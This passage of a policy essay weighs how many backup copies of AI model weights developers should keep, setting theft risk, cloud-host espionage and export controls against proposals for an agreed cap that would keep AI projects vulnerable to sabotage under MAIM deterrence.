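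These thresholds depend heavily on whether loss or theft is worse. If loss is ten times as bad as theft, a second copy is worthwhile once the yearly chance of attack passes 1%, and a fourth once it passes 10%. If theft is ten times as bad as loss, even a second copy is worthwhile only once that chance reaches 93%.

A company bears nearly the whole cost of losing a model, roughly the cost of retraining it plus the business it misses meanwhile. If the model is stolen, the company loses its lead, but other people suffer most of the harm if the thief uses the model to help make a weapon. A company deciding alone will therefore tend to keep more copies than the public would want. This is probably the best argument for government involvement on security grounds, although a government could also respond by requiring better protection for each copy.

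In practice, copies often share weaknesses. They may depend on the same software, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years. One administrator may have the passwords to every copy. The copies may also be in one region, as was the data that Amazon's customers lost in Bahrain.

Shared weaknesses reduce the extra theft risk from additional copies, because a thief who can open all five gains nothing over a thief who can open one. But they also limit how much additional copies help the weights survive. In the example, the chance of survival never exceeds 90%, however many copies the owner makes. The owner could restore some independence by using different software, administrators and countries for each copy, but a thief would then have more kinds of system to probe and would need to break into only the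 weakest. Thiergart advises making systems radically simpler to reach Level 5, since complexity gives attackers more openings.

### Serving copies and offline backups

The formula that treats each copy's risk as independent gives implausible results for serving copies. With 300 copies and a 2% annual risk each, the chance of at least one theft within the year would be 99.8%. Either the risk per copy is far smaller, or the copies share nearly all of it. Shared risk seems likely because identical machines run the same software behind the same controls. Adding a three-hundredth server to a building therefore gives a thief very little more to exploit, though installing the first server in a new company's building may add a lot.

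An offline backup is easier to protect from theft than a serving copy. A machine that answers users has to hold usable weights in its memory and accept messages from outside, while a tape in a vault does neither. The tape's owner can also encrypt it and keep the key somewhere else, perhaps split among several people, so that a thief who takes only the tape can't use the weights.

Suppose that a company's serving copies together carry a 10% risk of theft each year. Adding an encrypted tape with an independent risk of 0.1% raises the total to 10.1%. Adding a neglected backup with an independent risk of 2% instead raises it to 11.8%. How carefully an owner protects a backup therefore matters more than whether the backup exists. A cap that cut five well-kept tapes to two but ignored the serving copies would barely reduce the risk of theft.

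The comparison changes for a model with no serving copies. Once Anthropic takes a retired model off its servers, the weights it has promised to preserve may be the only ones left to steal. The same is true of a finished model that a company locks away because it seems too dangerous to use. A full training checkpoint is also more valuable than a serving copy to a thief with enough chips to resume training. And stealing a physical copy bypasses one of RAND's main defenses, a limit on how much data can leave a facility over its network. At the rates RAND suggests, smuggling out a large model over the network would take years, but an insider could carry a 40-terabyte cartridge out in a pocket.

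### Copies on other companies' computers

Serving a model to the public usually means putting copies of its weights on computers that belong to someone else. Under RAND's Level 3, a developer that rents from a cloud provider should use a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's government cloud, instead of the standard service. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many parts of the world, which suggests that weights are in many of those companies' ordinary data centers.

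In November 2025 this led to a public dispute about whether the hosts could steal the weights. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this had to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of these companies could order such a team to take Claude's weights. The team could alter the access logs or divert a new copy to a different machine, and then read the weights from the machine's memory. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

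Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, replied that the company applied the same standard of protection, without exception, in every cloud it used. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, pointed out that in May 2025 the company had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers that the standard covered. Karnofsky read this term as including people at the cloud hosts with authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky also doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft. For models of that generation, Karnofsky worried mainly about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and thought that theft by a cloud executive would add little to that risk. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would call another company's executives insiders. Karnofsky was not persuaded, but promised to push for clearer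 wording.

Others argued about the engineering. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. A technician at a server cannot simply copy what is on it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the further measures data centers would need. In 2024 RAND had also found that the secure modes then available on AI chips, which keep data encrypted while the chip works on it, did not protect against physical attacks.

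The independent review is good evidence that one rogue employee would fail to steal the weights. It is weaker evidence about a team with orders from executives, weeks of time and physical access to the machine, though nobody in the argument produced an example of such a theft. If Habryka is right about the danger, it depends mainly on how many companies host the model. A second host adds another set of executives and engineers who might steal it, whereas another server at the first host changes the risk little. A developer could reduce this risk by dropping a cloud provider without reducing its total number of copies.

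### Criminals and rival superpowers

The danger from theft depends on who the thief is. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests and monitors how customers use it. Thiergart points out that someone with the weights can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. A terrorist group might use a stolen model to design a pathogen, and a criminal gang might use it for hacking. Threats of retaliation work poorly on groups with no territory and little to lose, so the main protection is to keep the weights away from them.

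A rival superpower is much harder to stop than terrorists or insiders and, in some respects, less alarming. Dan Hendrycks favors securing weights against terrorists and insiders, at RAND's Level 3 or 4, over securing them against superpowers at Level 5, which he considers daunting and arguably much less crucial. A superpower already has dangerous weapons, and other states have ways to deter it from using them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

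Supporters of MAIM may even find theft useful. In a comment on their article, Adam Khoja, who defends the theory, says stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap in capabilities between states. A reader of Habryka's post similarly argued that a company has less reason to spend $100 billion on a training run if it expects rivals to steal the result. The reader also called bad security "the poor man's auditing agreement", because a state worried about a secret foreign project could use stolen weights to find out how dangerous the model is.

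If theft counts as maiming, backups weaken the threat of destruction but also give a rival more chances to steal the model and catch up. A supporter of MAIM who wanted a cap would have to show that backups weaken the threat of destruction more than they help a rival steal the model. This is probably true of well-guarded offline tapes, which are hard to steal and very likely to survive an attack, but probably not of serving copies, since one strike on a large data center destroys hundreds of them.

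There are good reasons to doubt that theft is stabilizing, though. A state that steals a model and has more chips to run it on could overtake the victim instead of just catching up. The thief may also guard its copies less well than the victim does, so terrorists who could not have robbed the original developer may be able to rob the thief. If the model is dangerous to operate, theft lets a second state operate it. Theft also does not stop the victim's project, so it offers little to a state that mainly fears the project will lose control of its AI.

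Keeping few copies would also leave a developer's methods exposed. A developer can gather its weights on a handful of guarded servers, but another RAND report notes that its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart warns that a few lines of code may be enough to speed up a competitor's research. A superpower with plenty of chips might gain more from such methods than from a finished model that will be out of date within months. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so it needs the weights. The case for few copies is therefore much stronger as a defense against small groups than against great powers.

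### Laws that restrict copies abroad

Governments have begun using export control law to restrict where weights may go. This law requires companies to get a license before sending sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that covered weights for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and made exceptions for a group of close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

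A little over a year later, on June 12, 2026, the same administration imposed a stricter control on a single company. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. LBC reported that Anthropic then asked Amazon to cut off the models for "all users in all regions".

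Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the crackdown plausible but the facts unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law because it applied to people who use a model without receiving a copy. By the end of June the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners, and a later Fable model is now available to the public.

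Although the order was not about backups, one like it would affect them. Anthropic would presumably have needed a license to store a tape in Luxembourg, and perhaps also to let a foreign engineer restore one in Virginia. The restriction on staff would be especially awkward for AI companies because, as Thiergart notes, an extremely high share of their technical employees are not US citizens.

China proposed its own controls in October 2026. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. A Chinese developer could therefore serve customers abroad from servers in China, but would need permission to put a restricted model in a foreign data center. The list was still a draft when ChinaTalk described it that month. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must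 register the listed technologies in advance.

The American and Chinese measures restrict where copies may go and who may use them, but not how many an owner may keep at home. A company could keep a hundred copies in one building and still comply. The measures also discourage the foreign backups that would be most likely to survive a war, since an owner that cannot get a license must keep every copy in its own country, which would be under attack.

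## The case for an agreed cap: keeping AI projects open to sabotage

The risk of theft gives an owner its own reasons to keep few copies. An agreed cap would ask the owner to keep few copies so that a rival could destroy them all, which is a much stranger request. The argument for it has three steps:

1. A state will hold back from a bid for AI dominance only if it expects sabotage to cost it the project.
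2. Hidden or foreign backups reduce what sabotage would cost.
3. States that want the deterrence to last should therefore agree to limit backups, as they would agree to limit fortification.

The first step follows from the definition of deterrence. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by MIRI, a California research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, describes deterrence as making an action less attractive by credibly threatening to penalize it. A state that can reload its model from a tape in another country has less to fear from a threat of sabotage. The second step holds only in part, because a backup does not replace chips.

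The third step is an inference. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centers, but their chapter on deterrence does not mention backups. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, does not mention them either. It advises states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Storing a backup tape in a vault is a form of hardening, but few people would call it drastic.

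Adam Khoja comes closest to stating the general principle, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article. Khoja argues that states should work to keep AI projects vulnerable as the technology changes, for example if training comes to need less centralized computing or if projects become harder to spy on. States that prefer mutual vulnerability could still agree to concentrate their chips, disclose where the chips are and what they are doing, and leave the buildings unhardened. Khoja's list of ways to escape MAIM includes dispersing chips, concealing progress and threatening all-out retaliation. The principle also covers backups, although the list does not include them.

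Some writers have considered giving up other kinds of protection. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. One is to build data centers in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people. Another is to stop short of RAND's Level 5 security, so that rivals can see into a project and their cyberattacks work better. Limiting backup copies would be a small further step for a country prepared to leave its projects open to foreign hackers.

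The best reason to agree on a cap is to keep hacking and covert sabotage effective, since MAIM relies mostly on them and backups can undo much of the damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. With a cap in place, a rival could still do serious damage by deleting files.

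The case for a cap assumes that MAIM describes the world, or soon will. Delaney gives about a 25% chance that MAIM dynamics will delay American AI by at least six months. The figure is the product of three estimates: 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it would then attack, and 60% that the United States would then back down. If Delaney is right, the deterrent that a cap is meant to protect probably does not exist.

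### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend only two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviets kept their defenses around Moscow, while the Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of completing it. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and prohibited both countries from deploying systems outside their own territory.

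Many people thought it perverse to limit defenses. When American officials pressed the idea in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defenses save lives and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. The Americans argued that defenses could make war more likely. A system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise strike, so it would most help the side that struck first. Each country would also build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses.

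Backups could have a similar effect if only one side had them and the spare chips to run them on. That side would recover first from an exchange of sabotage, so it would have less to fear from starting one.

The treaty lasted 30 years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

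A cap on backups would be open to the same complaint. An agreement between the United States and China would leave both exposed to threats from outside it, including Iranian drones, ransomware gangs and fires. An American company that lost a model to one of these because of a promise to China would have a strong case that the United States should withdraw.

The comparison also fails because a new backup takes only hours to make. Interceptors and their radars took years to build, so each side could expect plenty of warning if the other abandoned the treaty. In a crisis, both sides would want more copies immediately, and each might see the other's copying as preparation for a bid for dominance.

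### Designs for a cap

A cap could restrict the number, location, file type, or age of backups, or the range of models covered. The examples in the table are illustrative because nobody has published a design for such a cap.

| What the cap limits | Example | After a fire at the main site, the owner could | An attack could still cost the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Two backups of each model | Restore the latest version from either one | The model, if the attacker reaches both |
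| Location | No backups abroad or in hardened sites | Restore the latest version from another city | The model, if the attacker reaches every site in the country |
| Kind | No full training checkpoints off-site | Run the latest version, but not resume training cleanly | A clean restart of the interrupted run |
| Age | Off-site backups at least six months old | Restore a version from six months ago | At least six months of work |
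| Scope | Limits only on models above a capability line | Restore any model below the line without restriction | Whatever the other limits allow, for models above the line |

A limit on the number of copies is the simplest to state, but it achieves little by itself. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying any particular copy, independently of the rest. It then has an 81% chance of destroying both of two copies and about a 35% chance of destroying all of ten. If the chance per copy is only 30%, a single backup protects the model better than ten copies do at 90%. A saboteur's success depends mostly on whether the copies are within reach, so a numerical cap would also need a rule about location.

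A rule on location would keep backups inside the owner's country, much as the ABM Treaty banned systems outside national territory. It would prevent an owner from drawing a third country into the conflict but still permit a backup in another city, which is enough for nearly any civil emergency. Large countries could accept this more easily than small ones. A developer in Bahrain with no foreign copy, for example, could have lost everything in 2026. "Hardened" would also be difficult to define, because even an ordinary bank vault protects a coaster-sized cartridge well.

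A ban on storing full training checkpoints off-site would restrict backups of models still in training but not of finished models. It would probably slow a sabotaged project's recovery only slightly. A full checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which, with common settings, mostly reflect the last thousand or fewer updates to the weights. A project that had saved only the weights might have a rough restart, but it could rebuild the averages early in the resumed run.

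A rule on the age of backups is more promising because it sets a minimum on the damage an attack can do. If every surviving copy is six months old, destroying the main site sets the model back by at least six months. Delaney uses the same delay to define successful sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney put the United States' lead over China at roughly six months in 2025. When AI is advancing quickly, losing six months is a heavy loss. The rule also preserves some defense against slow corruption, since an old copy may predate the tampering.

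Under a cap, though, a fire could do as much damage as a saboteur. Few companies would accept the risk of losing half a year's work to faulty wiring, and their insurers might not allow it.

The copies that developers use to serve customers complicate each of these designs. A developer that answers customers from data centers on three continents has current copies of its model on all three, even if it keeps no backups on tape. A cap that counted those copies would prohibit much of the industry's business, but exempting them would leave developers with the backups the cap was meant to prevent.

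This difficulty is smaller for models that no customer uses yet, which are also the models most likely to be part of a bid for dominance. The most workable cap might therefore apply only to unreleased models above a capability threshold, and require that any off-site copy be in the owner's country and several months old. An ordinary outage would then not affect customers and would, at worst, set the developer back some months on its next model. The cap would still fail if a developer kept even one unreported backup tape.

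It would be hard to decide when the cap should start to apply. Hendrycks and Khoja offer one candidate, the point at which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They call this an intelligence recursion and consider it dangerous enough to justify sabotage. A cap that started only then might come too late, because the developer could already have made its backup copies, but one that started much earlier would cover many ordinary commercial models.

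### First-strike stability

Cold War strategists' best-known conclusion about what tempts a state to attack first seems to count against a cap. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) that nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if enough of them can survive a surprise attack, reach their targets and get through the defenses. Bombers parked at a few known bases might invite an attack rather than deter one.

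Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin applied this reasoning to arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). When both sides have vulnerable forces, each gains by striking first and knows the other does too, so a false alarm can start a war. Neither side gains much from acting quickly if both have forces that can survive an attack, so limits on weapons should preserve those forces.

If AI projects are like nuclear forces, fewer backups would make a first strike more tempting, because one successful raid could eliminate a rival's model for good. Mazarr raises a more general form of this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI systems and add redundancy, while both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.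 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on Cold War practice to argue for a more resilient AI industry. Backups would fit into either strategy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by standards meant for retaliation. MAIM's threat is preemptive, so it works even if no part of the attacker's own AI project could survive a strike.

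They are right that an AI project differs from a missile force. Destroying missiles in their silos disarms the enemy because those missiles are what it would strike back with. An AI project is more like a city under nuclear deterrence, valuable and within range of the other side's weapons. Khoja adds in a comment that sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A state that strikes first should therefore expect to lose its own project too. On this view, a backup resembles a missile defense for a city, and limiting backups could be stabilizing for the reasons behind the ABM Treaty.

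The distinction blurs as states use AI to fight. If a government relies on its best model to break into enemy networks and defend its own, destroying every copy partly disarms that government, and Wohlstetter's warning applies. The models a cap would most need to cover are probably the ones armed forces would most want to use.

Even without that complication, a strategy of preemption needs some restraint on its use. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts have included repeated attacks on a country with no nuclear weapons, and less than six months after the essay appeared, the United States and Israel were again at war with Iran. Attacks on China or the United States would carry far greater risks.

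A simple calculation shows why a cap could both strengthen deterrence and encourage attacks. Let *e* be the chance that an attack stops a project in time, and *p* the rival's estimate of the chance that the project is about to give its owner dominance. Let *L* be the rival's loss if the owner gains dominance, and *C* the harm the rival expects from attacking, including the risk of war. Attacking is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *L* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C* / (*e* × *L*). The table assumes that *C* is 30% of *L*, an invented figure.

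| Chance that an attack stops the project | Chance that a bid survives an attack | Suspicion needed to make attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | Attacking is never worthwhile |

A cap on backups raises the chance that an attack works. Suppose it raised that chance from 40% to 90%. A state making a bid for dominance would then have a 10% chance of surviving an attack instead of 60%, as supporters of MAIM want. But its rival could now justify attacking if it saw a one in three chance that the project was about to succeed, where it previously needed three in four. At that lower threshold, even with accurate estimates, two attacks out of three would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

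The calculation exaggerates the danger, however, because it assumes that a state must attack now or lose the chance. A state that expects it could still stop its rival's project next month can wait for better evidence. The pressure to attack early is greatest when the opportunity is about to disappear, such as when the rival has begun sending copies abroad. A cap that both sides trusted would reduce that pressure, but if they didn't trust it, a rumor of hidden tapes could bring the pressure back.

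A cap's effect on first-strike stability depends less on the number of backups than on whether each side expects the other to remain vulnerable. Neither Wohlstetter's argument about vulnerable bombers nor the reply that MAIM is preemptive settles whether a cap would improve stability.

### Coercion and premature attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, who were among MAIM's earliest critics, object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that it mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, and the threat of sabotage is a way to maintain a balance of power.

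Their answer is persuasive for a project that everyone recognizes as a bid for dominance. But a company training a better model for its customers may look much the same from outside, at least until late in the process. A negotiated cap would be less coercive than a bare threat, because both sides would have accepted it. A cap might also be hard to impose without an agreement. Khoja suggests that a state could unilaterally forbid large underground data centers by threatening to sabotage them. The state could watch for the excavation, but it could not see a rival copying weights to another backup tape.

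Agreement would be hard to reach because the country that is ahead has more to lose from staying vulnerable. An analysis from NIPP, an American defense policy think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and advanced chips, and so benefits from slowing everyone else down. The ABM Treaty was easier to agree on in this respect because the superpowers had roughly comparable nuclear forces when they signed it. NIPP also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over industrial inputs. Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise consider traditional arms control a poor fit. A cap on copies would be open to this criticism, although its purpose would be to preserve vulnerability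 rather than equalize the two countries' AI.

Each side would also be tempted to cheat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better by cooperating. If they play only once, they sabotage each other. A cap on backups creates a similar problem, because a secret backup gives a state an advantage if its rival complies and avoids a disadvantage if its rival cheats. States would have reason to comply only if they expected to keep dealing with each other and thought cheating would be discovered.

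Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. In their view, a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Here a cap would help MAIM. A state that stops voluntarily keeps its existing models and data centers, but one that continues could lose those models too if an attack destroys every copy. Backups remove this extra loss. A cap would restore it, but only by putting at risk models that hospitals and businesses may depend on.

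Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on hardening its projects, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Neither effect applies to backups at present, because they cost almost nothing and every careful company makes them for innocent reasons. Under a cap, an undeclared copy would be evidence of bad faith, but a system administrator's routine backup could also become a cause of war.

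The most serious objection is that states might attack too early. Rehman and colleagues, in a passage Mazarr quotes from the 2025 commentary, predict that each side would study the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because it would be hard to tell when the critical moment had arrived. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause premature attacks, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states would be frightened even if no one had written about MAIM, and that agreed limits, inspections and a clear ladder of escalation would reduce that fear.

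This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a description of the world, but a less convincing defense of a cap, which would deliberately make attacks more effective. Supporters of a cap would have to show that the added confidence and time to investigate outweighed the greater reward for attacking. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would help, but a cap without inspections would probably make matters worse.

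Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is true, a saboteur would have to rely mainly on hackers and insiders, and MAIM would depend even more on the files being vulnerable.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), and these talks would be the obvious place to discuss a cap. After Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on September 20, the two sides were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

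Presidents Trump and Xi met in the United States later that week, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. In November Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

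Copies of weights do not appear to have come up, and neither announcement mentions them. Starting a discussion would be awkward because a government that disclosed how many copies its companies keep, and where, would give saboteurs a list of targets. Lim and Kok also report accusations of AI theft between the two countries, which would make disclosure even harder.

The incident channel could be useful even without a cap. If a fire destroyed an American data center and the developer restored its model from a backup, Chinese intelligence might see a sudden transfer of data and a rush for spare chips. A message explaining the accident could prevent China from mistaking the recovery for a bid for AI dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty.

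## Whether a surviving backup lets a struck project recover

The case for a cap assumes that a struck project can recover if a backup survives and cannot recover otherwise. Both assumptions are doubtful. A backup is of little use to a state that has lost the data centers it needs to run the model, and a state that still has its chips and engineers can retrain a lost model. If chips and know-how determine how quickly a project recovers, the number of backups hardly matters.

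How much a surviving backup helps a struck project recover depends on the attack. Hackers might delete every copy of a model but leave the chips running. Missiles might destroy the chips but miss a copy in another city. A saboteur might corrupt training so subtly that the owner doesn't find out for months, if at all.

### Retraining a lost model

If attackers delete every copy but leave the chips intact, the owner has to repeat the training. The time this takes is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the training run divided by the number that the surviving chips can perform each second:

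time = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per chip per second)

At about 40% of its rated peak, Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, retraining a model that took 10^26 operations to train would need about 69 million chip-hours, which is 58 days on 50,000 chips or 19 months on 5,000.

The table also includes three real models, using estimates of their training operations from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch rates its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

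| Model | Training operations | 50,000 chips | 5,000 chips | 500 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3 days | 34 days | 11 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 38 days | just over a year | 10 years |
| Round-number example | 10^26 | 58 days | 19 months | 16 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | over 9 months | 8 years | 79 years |

The round number is somewhat high for many current models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese-language article from 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models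 to have used more, and those are the models an attacker would care about.

The formula is too optimistic in assuming that the training data and code survive and that the work divides evenly among any number of chips. Reinforcement learning does not always divide evenly, because a task that takes the model ten hours takes ten hours however many chips are available. The owner would also have to repeat its safety tests. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips would therefore probably still need weeks. However, the newest chips are more than twice as fast as an H100, which would shorten the recovery.

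The 69 million chip-hours would cost about $210 million at the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Mistral. That would hurt most companies, but a government that believed it was competing for world dominance would readily pay it. The delay matters more, but it is short for a well-equipped project. Deleting a 10^26-operation model would delay its owner by at least six months, Delaney's threshold for successful sabotage, only if the owner had fewer than about 16,000 chips left to retrain it.

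The skeptics are largely right about this kind of attack. If a cap on backups let hackers delete a model for good, a large project would lose about two months, provided it still knew how to train the model.

### What the staff still know

A surviving backup would probably let a struck project recover. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the methods that developers use to build and improve models. It is mainly about theft and has little on destruction, but the properties that make methods hard to guard also make them hard to destroy. Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough for one researcher to explain to another at a party, and researchers who were elsewhere when a missile destroyed their data center would still know them.

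Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between having a model and being able to build one. A thief who steals weights gets one model that works immediately, while a thief who steals a method gets nothing immediately but can apply it to every later model. Likewise, a victim of sabotage loses one model but keeps the ability to build its successors.

Know-how also makes the second training run much cheaper than the first, because the developer already knows which experiments failed and can skip them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on chip time for the final run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware was also used for many other things, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of V3's failed experiments.

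Methods keep improving as well. The RAND report estimates that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. More recently, Epoch's data show that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored almost as high on Epoch's general index of capabilities as GPT-5 had the previous August, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training operations. Some of that saving may come from training on the output of stronger models, which a developer that had just lost its best model could not do in the same way.

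If the threefold rate continued, a developer left with 500 chips could finish in about three and a half years by delaying its run, instead of 16 years by starting immediately. It would wait about two years and seven months, by which time training the same model would take only about 6 × 10^24 operations, and then train for another 11 months. With 5,000 chips, waiting would cut the total only from 19 months to about 17. The calculation assumes that better methods keep becoming available, and a developer with 500 chips could not test many of its own.

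A project can lose know-how if an attacker erases its code or kills its researchers. Some methods consist of tens of thousands of lines of code that nobody could reproduce from memory, so erasing every copy would do real damage, but a cap on weights would not prevent the owner from keeping extra copies of its code. Delaney includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers among the possible maiming attacks. Such a campaign would work better against a secretive developer than an open one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, as the main protection, dividing information so that few people know the whole of any method, which makes the method harder to steal but also easier to lose.

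### Saved weights without chips

A missile strike can leave the owner with a model but no hardware to run it on. This nearly happened to Yandex after the Ukrainian strikes of October 2026.

A backup saves its owner 69 million chip-hours of retraining, whether the owner has 500 chips or 50,000, and the owner can use those chip-hours to run the model instead. In the retraining table, this saving is 16 years with 500 chips and only 58 days with 50,000, but 500 chips can do only a hundredth as much with the saved model in the same time. An owner with fewer chips therefore gets the same benefit spread over many years, while its rivals move ahead.

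The exception is when the surviving chips can run a model but cannot easily train one. Training works best with thousands of chips in one place, joined by very fast connections. Running a copy takes only one server or a small group of them, so machines scattered over a hundred ordinary data centers could run hundreds of copies at once. The owner could use a backup immediately but would struggle to train a new model to replace it.

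According to Epoch AI, the best-funded frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although their share may grow a lot within a few years. The rest belongs to or serves other businesses, and a government could requisition whatever was on its territory. Restoring an ordinary service would not take many chips. DeepSeek served its users in February 2025 with at most 2,224. A company with 5,000 chips left and a good backup could have a popular chatbot working again within days. Without the backup, it might have to wait 19 months.

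A bid for dominance, however, would need far more chips than a chatbot does. The intelligence recursion that supporters of MAIM most want to be able to stop would need a huge fleet of AIs, and a few thousand chips could run only a small part of it. Destroying the chips stops such a project until they are replaced, even if the weights survive.

If a strike destroys a project's AI chips, how soon the project can use a surviving backup depends on the supply of new ones. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at that rate, chipmakers will sell about as much AI computing power in the next nine months as in all the years before. A country that lost all its AI chips but kept receiving its usual share of production could therefore replace the lost computing power in less than a year, as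 long as it had buildings and electricity for the new chips. Russia, which cannot easily buy advanced chips, would have to wait much longer.

Hackers can also try to destroy chips, but they may reach only some of them. MIRI's essay on deterrence cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before it was discovered in 2010. The worm probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips differ in design and sit in many companies' buildings, and an operator who noticed an attack could cut the power.

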